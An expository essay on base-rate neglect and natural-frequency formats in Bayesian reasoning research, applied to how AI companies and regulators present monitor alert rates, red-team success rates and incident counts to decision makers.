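# Presenting AI risk evidence to decision makers so that base rates are not neglected

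## Base rates and the numbers decision makers are shown

A base rate is how common something is in a population. If 10 of every 1,000 women who come for breast screening have cancer, the base rate is 1%. Base-rate neglect is judging how likely something is from a test result or a description while ignoring or underweighting the base rate. Psychologists have studied this error since the early 1970s, mostly by giving people short written problems about patients, taxicabs and students. They still disagree about how general it is and what causes it.

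The error matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the people who decide about AI risks rarely test the systems themselves. Regulators, ministers, company boards and safety officers rely on three kinds of figures produced by others. An evaluation score is the result of running a model, or a safety tool attached to it, on a prepared set of test cases. A red-team rate comes from testers who play the attacker. It is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of their goals that the testers achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts. An incident count is a tally of harms or near misses in actual use. To interpret any of these figures, a reader also needs to know how common the harm is or how large the group behind the figure is, and presentations often leave this out.

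### Bayes' theorem and the mammography problem

Two numbers describe how good a test is. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. Someone who has just received a positive result wants to know something else, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are real. *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication*, a paper on how doctors explain test results, concentrates on the positive predictive value for exactly this reason. Nobody can get to it from the sensitivity and the false positive rate alone. The calculation also needs the base rate, and Bayes' theorem is the rule for combining the three. With H for the condition, ¬H for its absence and D for a positive result:

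$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(H)\,P(D \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(D \mid H) + P(\neg H)\,P(D \mid \neg H)}$$

Here P(H) is the base rate, P(D | H) is the sensitivity, P(D | ¬H) is the false positive rate and P(H | D) is the positive predictive value. The positive predictive value is the number of real cases the test flags divided by the total number of cases it flags.

The standard illustration of base-rate neglect is the mammography problem. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) adapted it from a 1982 chapter by the physician David Eddy. A woman of forty in routine screening has a 1% probability of breast cancer. If she has cancer, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%. If she does not, it is 9.6%. The task is to estimate the probability that she has cancer, given a positive mammogram.

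$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.096} = 0.078$$

The answer is a little under 8%. The same facts look quite different as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe an old physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 patients. She needs to remember only how many patients with a symptom had the disease and how many did not. She can ignore the base rate because these two tallies already reflect it. Counts like these, all taken from one starting group, are called natural frequencies. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiments, people answered correctly more often when they were given natural frequencies.

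When Eddy gave physicians the problem in percentages, 95 of 100 answered between 70% and 80%, roughly ten times too high. They may have given the sensitivity, or something near it. The sensitivity of 80% is a share of the 10 women with cancer, but the question was about the 103 women with a positive result. The two percentages have different reference classes (the group a rate is calculated from), and the problem's wording doesn't draw attention to the difference.

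Eddy's result is weaker evidence than its frequent repetition suggests. Galloway (2011), in *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*, points out that Eddy described his respondents as "an informal group of approximately 100 physicians". Galloway, a London pathologist, gave British doctors and medical students a problem with nearly the same numbers, about a tissue stain that favours a rare tumour over a common one. The correct answer was 7.5%. Among 43 consultant pathologists, the median answer was 10%, which is fairly close, but the mean was about 30% because answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Thirty per cent of the consultants gave answers at least five times too high, and a third gave half the correct figure or less. Only about half of the consultants who took the survey answered the question. The consultants seem to have lacked a common method, with some making the mistake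 Eddy described, rather than to have shared a single bias.

### A monitor on a million conversations

Suppose an AI company runs a monitor, a program that scans users' conversations with a chatbot and flags the ones it classes as harmful. The figures are made up, but the structure is realistic. The monitor scans 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful ones, which is 90, and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Of the 10,089 alerts the company gets, 90 are real, so the positive predictive value is 0.9%, or about 1 in 112.

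| | Mammography | Conversation monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 1,000 women | 1,000,000 conversations |
| Real cases | 10 | 100 |
| Real cases flagged | 8 | 90 |
| Non-cases wrongly flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| All flagged | 103 | 10,089 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.8% | 0.9% |

As a test, the monitor is much better than the mammogram. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* (Ayal and Beyth-Marom, 2014) gives an equivalent form of Bayes' theorem: the odds after a positive result are the odds before it times the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate. A positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by about 8, while an alert multiplies the odds of harm by 90. But the odds of cancer start at 1 to 99 and the odds of harm at 1 to 9,999, so an alert raises the odds of harm to only about 1 to 111.

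The alerts are still useful, because a reviewer who reads flagged conversations will find harmful ones about 90 times as often as a reviewer who picks at random. But more than 99% of the flagged conversations are harmless, so the company cannot treat an alert as proof against the user. It also cannot tell a regulator that it "detected 10,089 harmful conversations", which would overstate the real number a hundredfold. Quoting the monitor's overall accuracy would not help either, because the monitor classifies 989,991 of the million conversations correctly, or 99.0%, while a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.99%.

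Evaluation scores, red-team rates and incident counts can each leave out the base rate in a different way. An evaluation score does so when the test set has a different mix of conversations from real use. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, a monitor that flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones would raise 450 correct alerts and 5 false ones. A board told that "99% of alerts are correct" would then badly overestimate the monitor's accuracy in the live service, where harmful conversations are much rarer. A red-team success rate of 40%, for example, is a share of the goals that the testers picked. It doesn't show how many tries each goal took or how many ordinary users ever attempt such a thing. An incident count needs to be divided by exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, to give a rate. If reports rise from 50 to 100 a year while conversations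 rise from one billion to four billion, the rate per conversation halves even though the count doubles.

### How general the error is

The classic evidence that people routinely get this arithmetic wrong comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They gave 114 graduate students in psychology a sketch of a student called Tom W., who was intelligent, orderly, rather dull in his writing and not much interested in other people. The students ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each. Their rankings correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with those of a second group, who had judged only how similar Tom was to the typical student in each field. More than 95% thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although a third group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students.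 The psychology students relied on the sketch even though their median estimate was that predictions from the kind of personality test behind it would be right only 23% of the time.

In Kahneman and Tversky's other well-known experiment, participants were told the base rate. They read five short descriptions of men, which they believed were drawn at random from a pool of 100 professionals, and judged the probability that each man was an engineer. One group was told that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in the second group should be 5.44 times those in the first, so a description that implies a 50% probability with 30 engineers in the pool should imply about 84% with 70. Participants' average judgments were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

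When the same people had no description, they used the base rate correctly, answering 30% and 70%. When they read about "Dick", a man whose description Kahneman and Tversky had written to carry no information about his job, both groups answered 50%, so the uninformative description made their estimates worse than no description did. An alarming chatbot transcript might have the same effect on a minister, though this extrapolates from judgments about whether someone was a lawyer.

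Kahneman and Tversky attributed base-rate neglect to representativeness, which means that people judge a case by how closely it resembles their picture of a category. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people also neglect base rates when there is no stereotype to compare the case with. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) uses a problem set in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness to a night-time hit-and-run says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green ones Green and wrongly call 17 of the 85 Blue ones Green, so the chance that the cab was Green is 12 in 29, or 41%. The median answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and only about one person in ten came near the correct figure.

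Bar-Hillel thought that people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant to them. She thought they understand the problem and can combine two uncertain facts when both seem relevant. In an earlier study that she describes, Lyon and Slovic gave participants reasoned arguments for relying on the base rate alone, the witness alone, or both, and half still chose the witness alone. In Bar-Hillel's own experiments, people did use base rates that they could interpret as a cause of the outcome. She also gives an example very close to the conversation monitor, in which companies run a polygraph on all their employees when only a few have done anything wrong. Even a highly accurate polygraph is then very likely to produce false accusations.

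By the 1990s the fallacy was in textbooks, and Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had been "oversold" on it. Koehler read the literature as showing that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and that how much depends on the task. This seems right as far as it goes, since even the engineer-lawyer experiment produced a small but statistically significant shift of five points, and Galloway's median pathologist was close to the correct answer. The claim that people underweight base rates survives this criticism much better than the claim that they ignore them. The format of the studies is another reason for caution. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* notes that most of them give participants something like an algebra word problem, which is not how a doctor (or a regulator) usually encounters a risk.

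Koehler's other complaint is about how experiments define a correct answer. An experimenter can announce that there are 30 engineers in the pool, but real base rates are ambiguous, unreliable and unstable, and it may be far from obvious which one applies. Gigerenzer gives an example in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, a commentary on Koehler's article. Before a compulsory HIV test for an American green card, he worked out what a positive result would mean. Of every 10,000 German men, about 2 had the virus and would almost certainly test positive, and about 50 of the others would test positive too, so a positive result meant roughly a 4% chance of infection. But he belonged to several groups with different infection rates, and could not say which one should supply the base rate. Galloway raises the same difficulty with tissue stains. The relevant population is all the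 patients whose slides would look the same to the particular pathologist reading them, and hardly anyone has data on it.

People can also get the base rate itself wrong, besides giving it too little weight. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* found that doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants overestimated the probability of disease both before and after the test. Showing such readers how to combine the numbers would not correct their initial estimate.

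This part of Koehler's objection applies fully to the monitor. The figure of 100 harmful conversations in a million is assumed, and a real company would not know the true figure because it needs the monitor to find harmful conversations. Still, uncertainty about the base rate does not justify relying on the 90% instead. An alert from this monitor is more likely to be real than false only if more than about 1 in 91 conversations is harmful, and a company can often judge whether that is plausible without knowing the exact rate.

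In a reply to the commentaries, Koehler reported general agreement that simple conclusions about a universal fallacy were not appropriate, and that it was more useful to study when people give base rates more or less weight. His original article had already identified one condition that a briefing writer can control. People give base rates more weight when they can represent them as frequencies.

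## How much natural frequencies help

The best-known evidence that frequencies help people with base rates comes from experiments that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage published in 1995. They favor the format largely because it makes the arithmetic easier. Mathematically equivalent statements can take different amounts of work to calculate with, just as long division is much harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones.

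In the mammography problem, a reader given percentages has to work out that 99% of the women have no cancer, multiply 1% by 80%, multiply 99% by 9.6%, add the two products, and divide the first product by the sum. A reader given natural frequencies only has to add the 8 women with cancer who test positive to the 95 without cancer who also do, and divide 8 by the total.

The shortcut works only if both counts come from a single group whose make-up nobody fixed in advance, unlike the test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations. Rewriting each percentage separately, as "80 out of 100" and "96 out of 1,000", doesn't help, because each figure still has its own reference class and the reader still has to account for the base rate.

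### The 1995 experiments

The usual percentage version of the mammography problem gives the reader three facts, but two counts are enough to solve it. People might do better with two counts just because they have less to read, so Gigerenzer and Hoffrage varied the number of facts separately from the format. They called the three-fact version the standard menu and the two-fact version the short menu, and wrote every problem in all four combinations of menu and format. The table shows the facts for mammography and the share of correct answers across all the problems.

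| Format and menu | Facts given | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, standard menu | 1% have cancer; 80% of those test positive; 9.6% of the others test positive | 16% |
| Percentages, short menu | 10.3% test positive; 0.8% have cancer and test positive | 28% |
| Natural frequencies, standard menu | 10 of 1,000 have cancer; 8 of those 10 test positive; 95 of the other 990 test positive | 46% |
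| Natural frequencies, short menu | 103 of 1,000 test positive; 8 of 1,000 have cancer and test positive | 50% |

The participants were 60 students at the University of Salzburg, most of them in psychology, and none knew Bayes' theorem. Each student worked through 15 problems twice, a week apart, once in percentages and once in natural frequencies, and wrote down their reasoning. The problems included the taxicab problem, an HIV test and whether a man with a Rolex was a pimp. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as correct only if it matched the result from Bayes' theorem, rounded up or down to a whole percentage point, and the student's notes showed valid reasoning. They allowed errors in the final division.

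Later papers quote one of two pairs of figures for these results. The review *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, for instance, gives 48% against 22%, the averages over the two menus. The other common pair, 46% against 16%, is for the standard menu alone. Both are correct, but the second is the more useful comparison for anyone who would otherwise report a base rate, a sensitivity and a false positive rate as percentages. Both pairs are shares of answers, not of participants as the review describes them, since each student gave 30 answers.

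The benefit appeared in all 15 problems, with the standard percentages producing the fewest correct answers in each. The notes also show that two mistakes that ignore the base rate became rarer with natural frequencies. With the standard menu, 67 of the 433 answers to percentage problems repeated the sensitivity, compared with 36 of the 445 answers to natural-frequency problems. Answers that subtracted the false positive rate from the sensitivity fell from 30 to 4.

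In a smaller experiment in the same paper, fifteen students at the University of Konstanz each solved 72 problems, all stated in percentages. Half of the problems gave probabilities for one person ("if a woman has breast cancer, the probability is 80%...") and half gave percentages of a group ("80% of women with breast cancer..."). The students got 66 of 540 right with the first wording and 60 of 540 with the second, so mentioning a group is not enough. In a briefing, "The monitor flags 90% of harmful conversations" describes a group of conversations but still uses the format that people handle badly.

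The Salzburg students spent an average of 73 minutes on their first 15 problems, or about five minutes each. A board member probably spends less time than that on one line of a risk report.

### The 2017 meta-analysis

Over the next two decades, many other researchers ran the same comparison and reported success rates from 0 to 90%. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled the results in a 2017 meta-analysis, reprinted as a chapter of Jacobs's doctoral thesis, *On the Significance of Information* (2021). They collected 226 performance estimates from 35 studies that had tested both formats, with 9,611 participants in total. They coded each study on 15 characteristics and used a statistical model to separate the effects of those characteristics from the effect of the format.

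For the simplest study design, the model's estimates are 4% correct answers with conditional probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs also report an odds ratio of 7.10, meaning that the odds of a correct answer are about seven times as high with natural frequencies. The odds ratio makes the improvement seem larger than it is because the starting point is only 4%. Out of 100 readers, about 20 more answer correctly with natural frequencies, but 76 still answer incorrectly.

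These rates are well below those of 1995. Gigerenzer was one of the reviewers of Jacobs's thesis, so the lower estimate doesn't come from an opponent of his work. Practice may explain part of the difference. McDowell and Jacobs found that giving people several problems affects performance in both formats, and in Salzburg the share of correct answers across all versions rose from 30% in the first session to 38% in the second. Some later results are higher. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021), participants who had only text solved 6% of the problems with probabilities and 42% with natural frequencies. The median time for a correct answer was about ten minutes with probabilities and a little over four with natural frequencies.

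Several features of a problem affect how well people do, and a briefing writer controls most of them. A visual aid had the largest effect in the meta-analysis, adding 22 or 23 percentage points depending on the format. That is slightly more than natural frequencies add, but a visual aid helps about equally with either format, so it hardly changes the gap between them. A short menu narrows the gap because it removes most of the multiplication for readers of percentages. In the Salzburg data, it raised their success rate by 12 points and that of natural-frequency readers by only 4, which reduced the advantage of natural frequencies from 30 points to 22.

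Even with natural frequencies, people succeed less often when a problem takes more work. In an experiment by Ayal and Beyth-Marom that the meta-analysis describes, 55% of participants solved a natural-frequency problem that needed one step and 10% solved one that needed four. People who read counts and then have to give a probability also tend to do worse than people who can answer "___ out of ___". Evidence is mixed on whether people who read percentages do worse when asked for counts. Measured success also depends on the scoring rule, since a lenient rule accepts answers that only happen to fall near the correct figure.

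Of the 226 estimates in the meta-analysis, 188 came from students and professionals, so it provides less evidence about the general public than its size suggests. Even among students, natural frequencies may not help everyone equally. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who scored high in numeracy, the ability to work with numbers.

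### Turning the counts back into percentages

Three quarters of people still fail to solve Bayesian problems presented in natural frequencies, even though the solution takes only one addition and one division. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) looked at what people do with the counts. They had noticed in questionnaires from their earlier studies that some participants converted natural frequencies into probabilities before calculating.

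Weber and colleagues tested this on 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. Each student solved one problem in percentages and one in natural frequencies, with a pocket calculator and no time limit, and wrote down every calculation. One problem was about heroin addiction and the other about drunk drivers. For the natural-frequency version, they asked for a "proportion", which a student could give as 5% or as 10 out of 200. For the percentage version, they mentioned a sample of 10,000 or 100,000 people, so that students could convert the percentages into counts.

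In 49% of the natural-frequency tasks, students did the calculation with probabilities. Only 18% of the percentage tasks prompted a switch the other way. What students calculated with made much more difference than what they had read:

| Students read | Students calculated with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Percentages | Natural frequencies | 53% |
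| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |
| Natural frequencies | Percentages | 9% |

Overall, the students solved 36% of the natural-frequency tasks and 20% of the percentage tasks. About seven in ten of the wrong answers to natural-frequency tasks came from students who had converted the natural frequencies instead of using them, based on the rates in the table and the 49% who converted.

Weber and colleagues attribute the conversion to the Einstellung effect, the tendency to keep using a familiar method when a simpler one is available. German schools teach probability calculations for years and hardly mention natural frequencies. Some students may also have felt that counts were not proper mathematics. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

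A comparison within the sample makes it less likely that students who used counts did better only because they were better at mathematics. The 42 students preparing to teach at academic secondary schools got 50% of their answers right, against 21% for everyone else, but they used natural frequencies about as often (32% of the time, against 35%). The experiment may have encouraged students to convert counts into probabilities. The word "proportion" allowed a percentage as an answer, and every task came with a tree diagram to draw or consult, which German students associate with probabilities. A question that ends in "___ out of ___" would probably lead fewer people to convert. Even so, 39% of the answers from students who read counts and stayed with them were wrong, so conversion doesn't explain all the errors.

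Natural frequencies raised the success rate from 22% to 51% on the heroin addiction problem but only from 19% to 22% on the drunk-driving problem. Weber and colleagues point to the grammar of the drunk-driving question, which had two relative clauses where the heroin question had one. The problems also used different numbers, so this explanation is only a guess, but later experiments supported it.

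### The wording of the counts

Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults from a British online panel. They started from medical screening problems that earlier researchers had used and rewrote the sentences without changing the numbers. One problem concerns a prenatal test for Down syndrome. Both versions begin by saying that 15 of every 10,000 pregnant women are carrying a child with the condition. In paraphrase, they continue like this:

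| | Standard wording | Improved wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positives | If the child has Down syndrome, a positive test is not certain. 12 of every 15 such women test positive. | 12 women test positive out of the 15 whose child has Down syndrome. |
| False positives | If the child does not have it, a positive test is still possible. 799 of every 9,985 such women test positive. | In addition to those 12, another 799 women test positive out of the remaining 9,985, whose child does not have it. |
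| Question | Of a new sample of women who tested positive, how many have a child with Down syndrome? | How many women have a child with Down syndrome out of the women who tested positive? |

The improved version identifies the group each number refers to, so the reader doesn't have to work out who "such women" are. The phrase "in addition to those 12" signals that the two counts need to be added. The question lists the two quantities in the order the reader has to write them down.

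Sirota and colleagues scored answers strictly, accepting only the exact result (with some rounding for percentages). These are the shares of correct answers:

| Experiment | Percentages | Natural frequencies, standard wording | Natural frequencies, improved wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diabetes | 3.4% | 1.0% | 11.2% |
| 2. Diabetes | not tested | 1.9% | 9.6% |
| 3. Diabetes | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.3%* |
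| 4. Down syndrome | not tested | 1.5% | 27.6% |
| 5. Down syndrome | not tested | 1.9% | 21.1% |
| 6. Down syndrome, easier numbers | 4.3%† | 4.0% | 22.7% |
| 7. Unnamed genetic illness | 0.5% | 4.0% | 13.4% |

*This version also explained why false positives happen and asked about the same people the problem described, not a new sample. †This version used percentages of a group, in the improved wording.

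With the standard wording, natural frequencies gave no reliable benefit over percentages in any of the experiments. The seventh experiment came closest, but the difference between 4.0% and 0.5% narrowly missed the significance threshold that Sirota and colleagues had set to allow for several comparisons. Improving the wording added 14.6 points on average.

Most of these comparisons don't show that natural frequencies themselves help, because usually only the natural-frequency version got the improved wording. Only the sixth experiment used the improved wording for both formats, and natural frequencies did better there, 22.7% to 4.3%. Good wording and natural frequencies each seem to be of little use to this audience without the other, though one experiment is weak evidence for that.

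The fifth experiment tested the two parts of the rewrite separately and together. Improving only the question produced 6.0% correct answers, which was not reliably better than the standard wording. Improving only the description of the facts produced 11.2%, and improving both produced 21.1%. Sirota and colleagues then gave all 849 participants the bare sum, 12 out of (12 + 799), and 86.7% got it right, though only 10.0% of them had solved the word problem. People found it hard to work out from the text which numbers to put into the sum.

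The wrong answers followed a pattern too. In the first experiment, readers of the standard wording gave 84 answers between 1% and 2%, close to the correct 1.9%. Only 2 of these were correct, and 70 repeated the base rate of 100 in 10,000. Someone who did this with the conversation monitor would conclude that 1 alert in 10,000 was real, when the true figure is 1 in 112. Natural frequencies can therefore lead a confused reader to put almost no trust in a positive result, whereas readers of percentages tend to trust it far too much.

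Sirota and colleagues don't think their results contradict the meta-analysis. They tested members of the public on medical problems, and earlier researchers had found lower scores for both that group and that kind of material. Low effort may have contributed, since the panel earned 30 pence for a three-minute questionnaire in several of the experiments. But busy people outside a university probably read in conditions closer to these than to an hour in a Salzburg laboratory.

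### Rewriting the monitor example

None of these experiments involved AI systems, so applying them to the conversation monitor is an extrapolation. In the standard wording, its figures would read as follows:

> Of every 1,000,000 conversations, 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of every 100 harmful conversations and 9,999 of every 999,900 harmless ones. In a new sample of flagged conversations, how many do you expect to be harmful?

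These are natural frequencies, and a writer could fairly claim to have followed the advice of 1995. But "such conversations" means harmful ones in one sentence and harmless ones two sentences later, and nothing tells the reader to add 90 and 9,999. The improved wording would be:

> Of every 1,000,000 conversations, 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. How many of the flagged conversations are harmful?

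The answer to both is 90 out of 10,089. A smaller starting group makes the numbers easier to take in. Of 100,000 conversations, 10 are harmful and the monitor flags 9 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. A group of 10,000 would be too small, because it would contain only one harmful conversation, and 90% of one is not a whole number.

On the evidence of the panel experiments, most readers would still get the improved version wrong. Sirota and colleagues conclude that the simplest course is to spare people the calculation altogether, by giving them the final figure with an explanation of where it comes from. A company reporting to its board has no reason to set a puzzle anyway. It can put the answer first and the counts after it:

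> Fewer than 1 in 100 of the conversations the monitor flags are harmful. In 100,000 conversations, it flags about 1,009, of which 9 are harmful and about 1,000 are harmless. It misses 1 harmful conversation.

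## The disputes over natural frequencies

Researchers disagree about whether to count an answer as a success when the estimate is far off but the decision is right. For example, a reader might think that 1 alert in 10,000 is real, when the true figure is 1 in 112, and still decide correctly that an alert alone is not enough to ban a user. How researchers score such answers can determine whether they conclude that natural frequencies help. They also disagree about why the format works and which numbers count as natural frequencies.

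### What counts as a right answer

In 2009 Galesic, Gigerenzer and Straubinger reported that about half of a sample of the general public, including older people and people who were poor with numbers, could interpret medical tests described in natural frequencies. One problem was about the prenatal test for Down syndrome that Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich later reworded, and its correct answer was 1.5%. The other was about a genetic test for diabetes, and its correct answer was just under 1%. Galesic and her colleagues accepted any answer below 5%, because they wanted to know whether people's estimates were good enough for a health decision.

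Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Natural frequencies do not foster public understanding of medical test results* (2016), objected that this cutoff lets in one of the commonest mistakes. Someone who just repeats the base rate of Down syndrome answers 15 out of 10,000, which is below 5% and therefore passes. They repeated the study with 160 US residents from an online panel, 40 for each combination of problem and format, and scored the answers in three ways:

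| Answers accepted | Down syndrome, natural frequencies | Down syndrome, percentages | Diabetes, natural frequencies | Diabetes, percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything below 5% | 62% | 15% | 60% | 17% |
| Within a tenth of the correct answer | 7% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| The exact answer only | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

In a group of 40, 2% is one person. Nearly half of the answers that passed under the loosest rule repeated the base rate, and most of the rest were wrong answers that fitted no familiar pattern. Yet most participants had a university degree, and the median score on a numeracy test was 10 out of 11.

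People who repeat the base rate on these two problems still correctly conclude that the child is probably healthy. Pighin and colleagues therefore ran a second study, with 104 new participants and a more accurate prenatal test. In this version, 15 of every 25 positive results were real, so the correct answer was 60%. Exact answers were a little more common with natural frequencies (16%, against 6% with percentages), though the difference could easily be due to chance. But only 20% of the people who read natural frequencies put the chance of Down syndrome above half, compared with 71% of those who read percentages. The most common answer to the natural-frequency version, given by 44% of its readers, was again the base rate, 15 in 10,000.

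McDowell, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2018), in *Natural Frequencies Do Foster Public Understanding of Medical Tests*, replied that sorting answers by whether they fall above or below 50%, which they called the "50%-Split", gives credit for known errors. The breakdown of answers that Pighin and colleagues published supports this. In the percentage group, 37% had subtracted the false positive rate from the sensitivity. Because the test caught every case and gave very few false positives, the result was nearly 100%, which is badly wrong but on the correct side of 50%. Only 3 of the 35 percentage readers whose answers fell on the correct side had the right answer, compared with 9 of the 11 such natural-frequency readers.

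McDowell and colleagues also applied the 50%-Split to 21 other problems, and in 19 of them it did not support Pighin and colleagues' conclusion. They found that natural frequencies brought people's estimates closer to the correct answer on average.

I̶t seems likely that both of these results depend on the problems that researchers tend to set.

In the classic problems, the condition is rare and the positive predictive value is low, so an answer that is too close to the base rate is still on the correct side of 50%. Scoring by average distance from the correct answer can also favor such answers. For the conversation monitor, where 0.9% of alerts are real, a reader who answers 0.01% is off by less than one percentage point and a reader who answers 90% is off by 89, although each is wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

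The 2009 result is therefore poor evidence that the public can work out a positive predictive value. Natural frequencies do produce more exact answers, as the reply argues and the 2017 meta-analysis supports with far more data. But the reply doesn't resolve a problem raised by the second study. When people given natural frequencies answer wrongly, their answers tend toward the base rate, which is harmless only when most positive results are false. A better monitor might flag 90 of the 100 harmful conversations in a million and only 60 of the harmless ones, so 60% of its 150 alerts would be real. An executive who mistook the base rate for the share of real alerts would think only 1 alert in 10,000 deserved attention, and might leave them all unread.

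Pighin and colleagues also object that patients want to know about their own case, not about a group. They quote a novel by Max Frisch in which a woman dismisses the death rate from snake bites because she has one daughter, not a hundred. This objection has less force for a regulator, whose decision about a monitor covers all of its alerts, than for the user whose conversation the monitor has flagged.

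### Why counts help

One explanation, the ecological account, is that human minds are adapted to counts, because people encountered events one at a time long before anyone invented percentages. In 1996, Cosmides and Tooby proposed the strongest version, an evolved mental module that takes frequencies as its input. On a disease problem, 72% of their participants answered correctly when given frequencies, compared with 12% when given probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made the milder claim that the mental procedures people use for such problems are suited to counts.

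On the rival nested-sets account, which goes back to Tversky and Kahneman, natural frequencies help because they make clear which group is contained in which. If so, any other format that makes this clear should help about as much.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs a problem that asks about the probability of a single event but still makes the subsets clear. Girotto and Gonzalez (2001), in *Solving probabilistic and statistical problems*, wrote one in "chances". A person who takes a test has 4 chances out of 100 of being infected. Three of those 4 chances are associated with a positive result, as are 12 of the 96 chances of not being infected, so the chances of infection given a positive result are 3 out of 15. They asked some students directly for the chances that a test taker named Pierre is infected if he tests positive. They asked others first for Pierre's chances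 of testing positive, and then for how many of those chances are associated with infection.

| | Direct question | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Chances | 8% correct | 43% correct |
| Natural frequencies | 18% correct | 58% correct |

The two-step question added 35 or 40 points, while switching from chances to frequencies added 10 or 15, which was not a reliable difference. Girotto and Gonzalez also showed that nobody solved the frequency problem when the counts came from separate samples. When the text gave the number of uninfected people who tested negative, so that readers had to subtract to find the false positives, 35% succeeded instead of 53%.

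Barbey and Sloman's *Base-rate respect* (2007) collects these and similar results. In an experiment by Macchi, 33% of people solved a problem in percentages when the text presented each figure as part of a group it had already named, and 40% solved the natural-frequency version. Without that structure, 6% solved the probability version and 3% the frequency version. Barbey and Sloman concluded that the structure accounts for the improvement. They also cited evidence that students do better if they attend more selective universities or are paid, which would be surprising if the task only needed an automatic mental module.

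In a commentary printed with the review, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage answered that chances are natural frequencies under another name, since the numbers and the calculation are the same. They argued that chances are not ordinary probabilities, because reducing "12 out of 96" to 0.125 loses the advantage. They added that their 1995 explanation had always been about easier computation, and that the nested-sets account only rephrased it. Girotto and Gonzalez had disputed the point about chances in an earlier exchange, *Chances and frequencies in probabilistic reasoning*.

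Much of this disagreement is about what the term "natural frequencies" covers. If it covers chances, then no experiment with chances can be evidence against natural frequencies. Experiments can still test whether people find countable things especially easy to reason about, but the findings conflict. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, cite later experiments in which chances worked less well than counts of people, and participants did better if they thought of the chances as counts. These results favor the ecological account.

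Other experiments suggest that people have to think hard even when they are given natural frequencies. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer (2014), in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, found that measures of analytical thinking predicted success with both natural frequencies and probabilities. In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, participants did poorly with natural frequencies when they had to keep a demanding second task in mind. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, describe a training experiment that also supports this. Students who trained on chances improved as much as those who trained on frequencies, with 64–74% correct afterward and about 55% a week later.

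Reviewers disagree about this literature. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (2015) called the ecological approach "clearly better" than its rival, while Fenwick and colleagues treat the two as complementary. The strong claim that people have a dedicated mental module looks hard to defend because effort, ability and the form of the question matter so much. People could still have a weaker preference for countable things. Johnson and Tubau point out that both camps agree that frequencies without the subset structure are hardly better than percentages.

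### When the document has to use percentages

A regulator's template or a company's house style may require percentages. The ecological account has little to offer such a writer except the advice to put counts beside them. The nested-sets account suggests something more specific, which is to take every percentage from the same total and say what each is part of. For the original monitor, that would give:

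> The monitor flags 1.009% of all conversations. This is made up of 0.009% that are harmful and 1.000% that are harmless.

A reader can now divide 0.009 by 1.009 without bringing in the base rate, because both figures are shares of all conversations. This format, called the short menu, helped readers of percentages in Salzburg. But figures with three decimal places are hard to read, and rare harms will always produce them.

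Another possibility is to explain why false positives happen. Krynski and Tenenbaum argued in 2007 that people reason with a mental model of causes, and that a false positive rate given without a cause doesn't fit into that model. In one of their experiments, all participants read that 1% of women have breast cancer and that 80% of those test positive. In one version, they also read that 15% of women without cancer test positive. In the other, they read instead that 30% of women have a benign cyst and that half of these test positive. In both versions, a woman who tests positive has about a 5% chance of having cancer. Roughly 15% of participants solved the first version and 45% the second, and answers that ignored the base rate fell from about 30% to under 10%.

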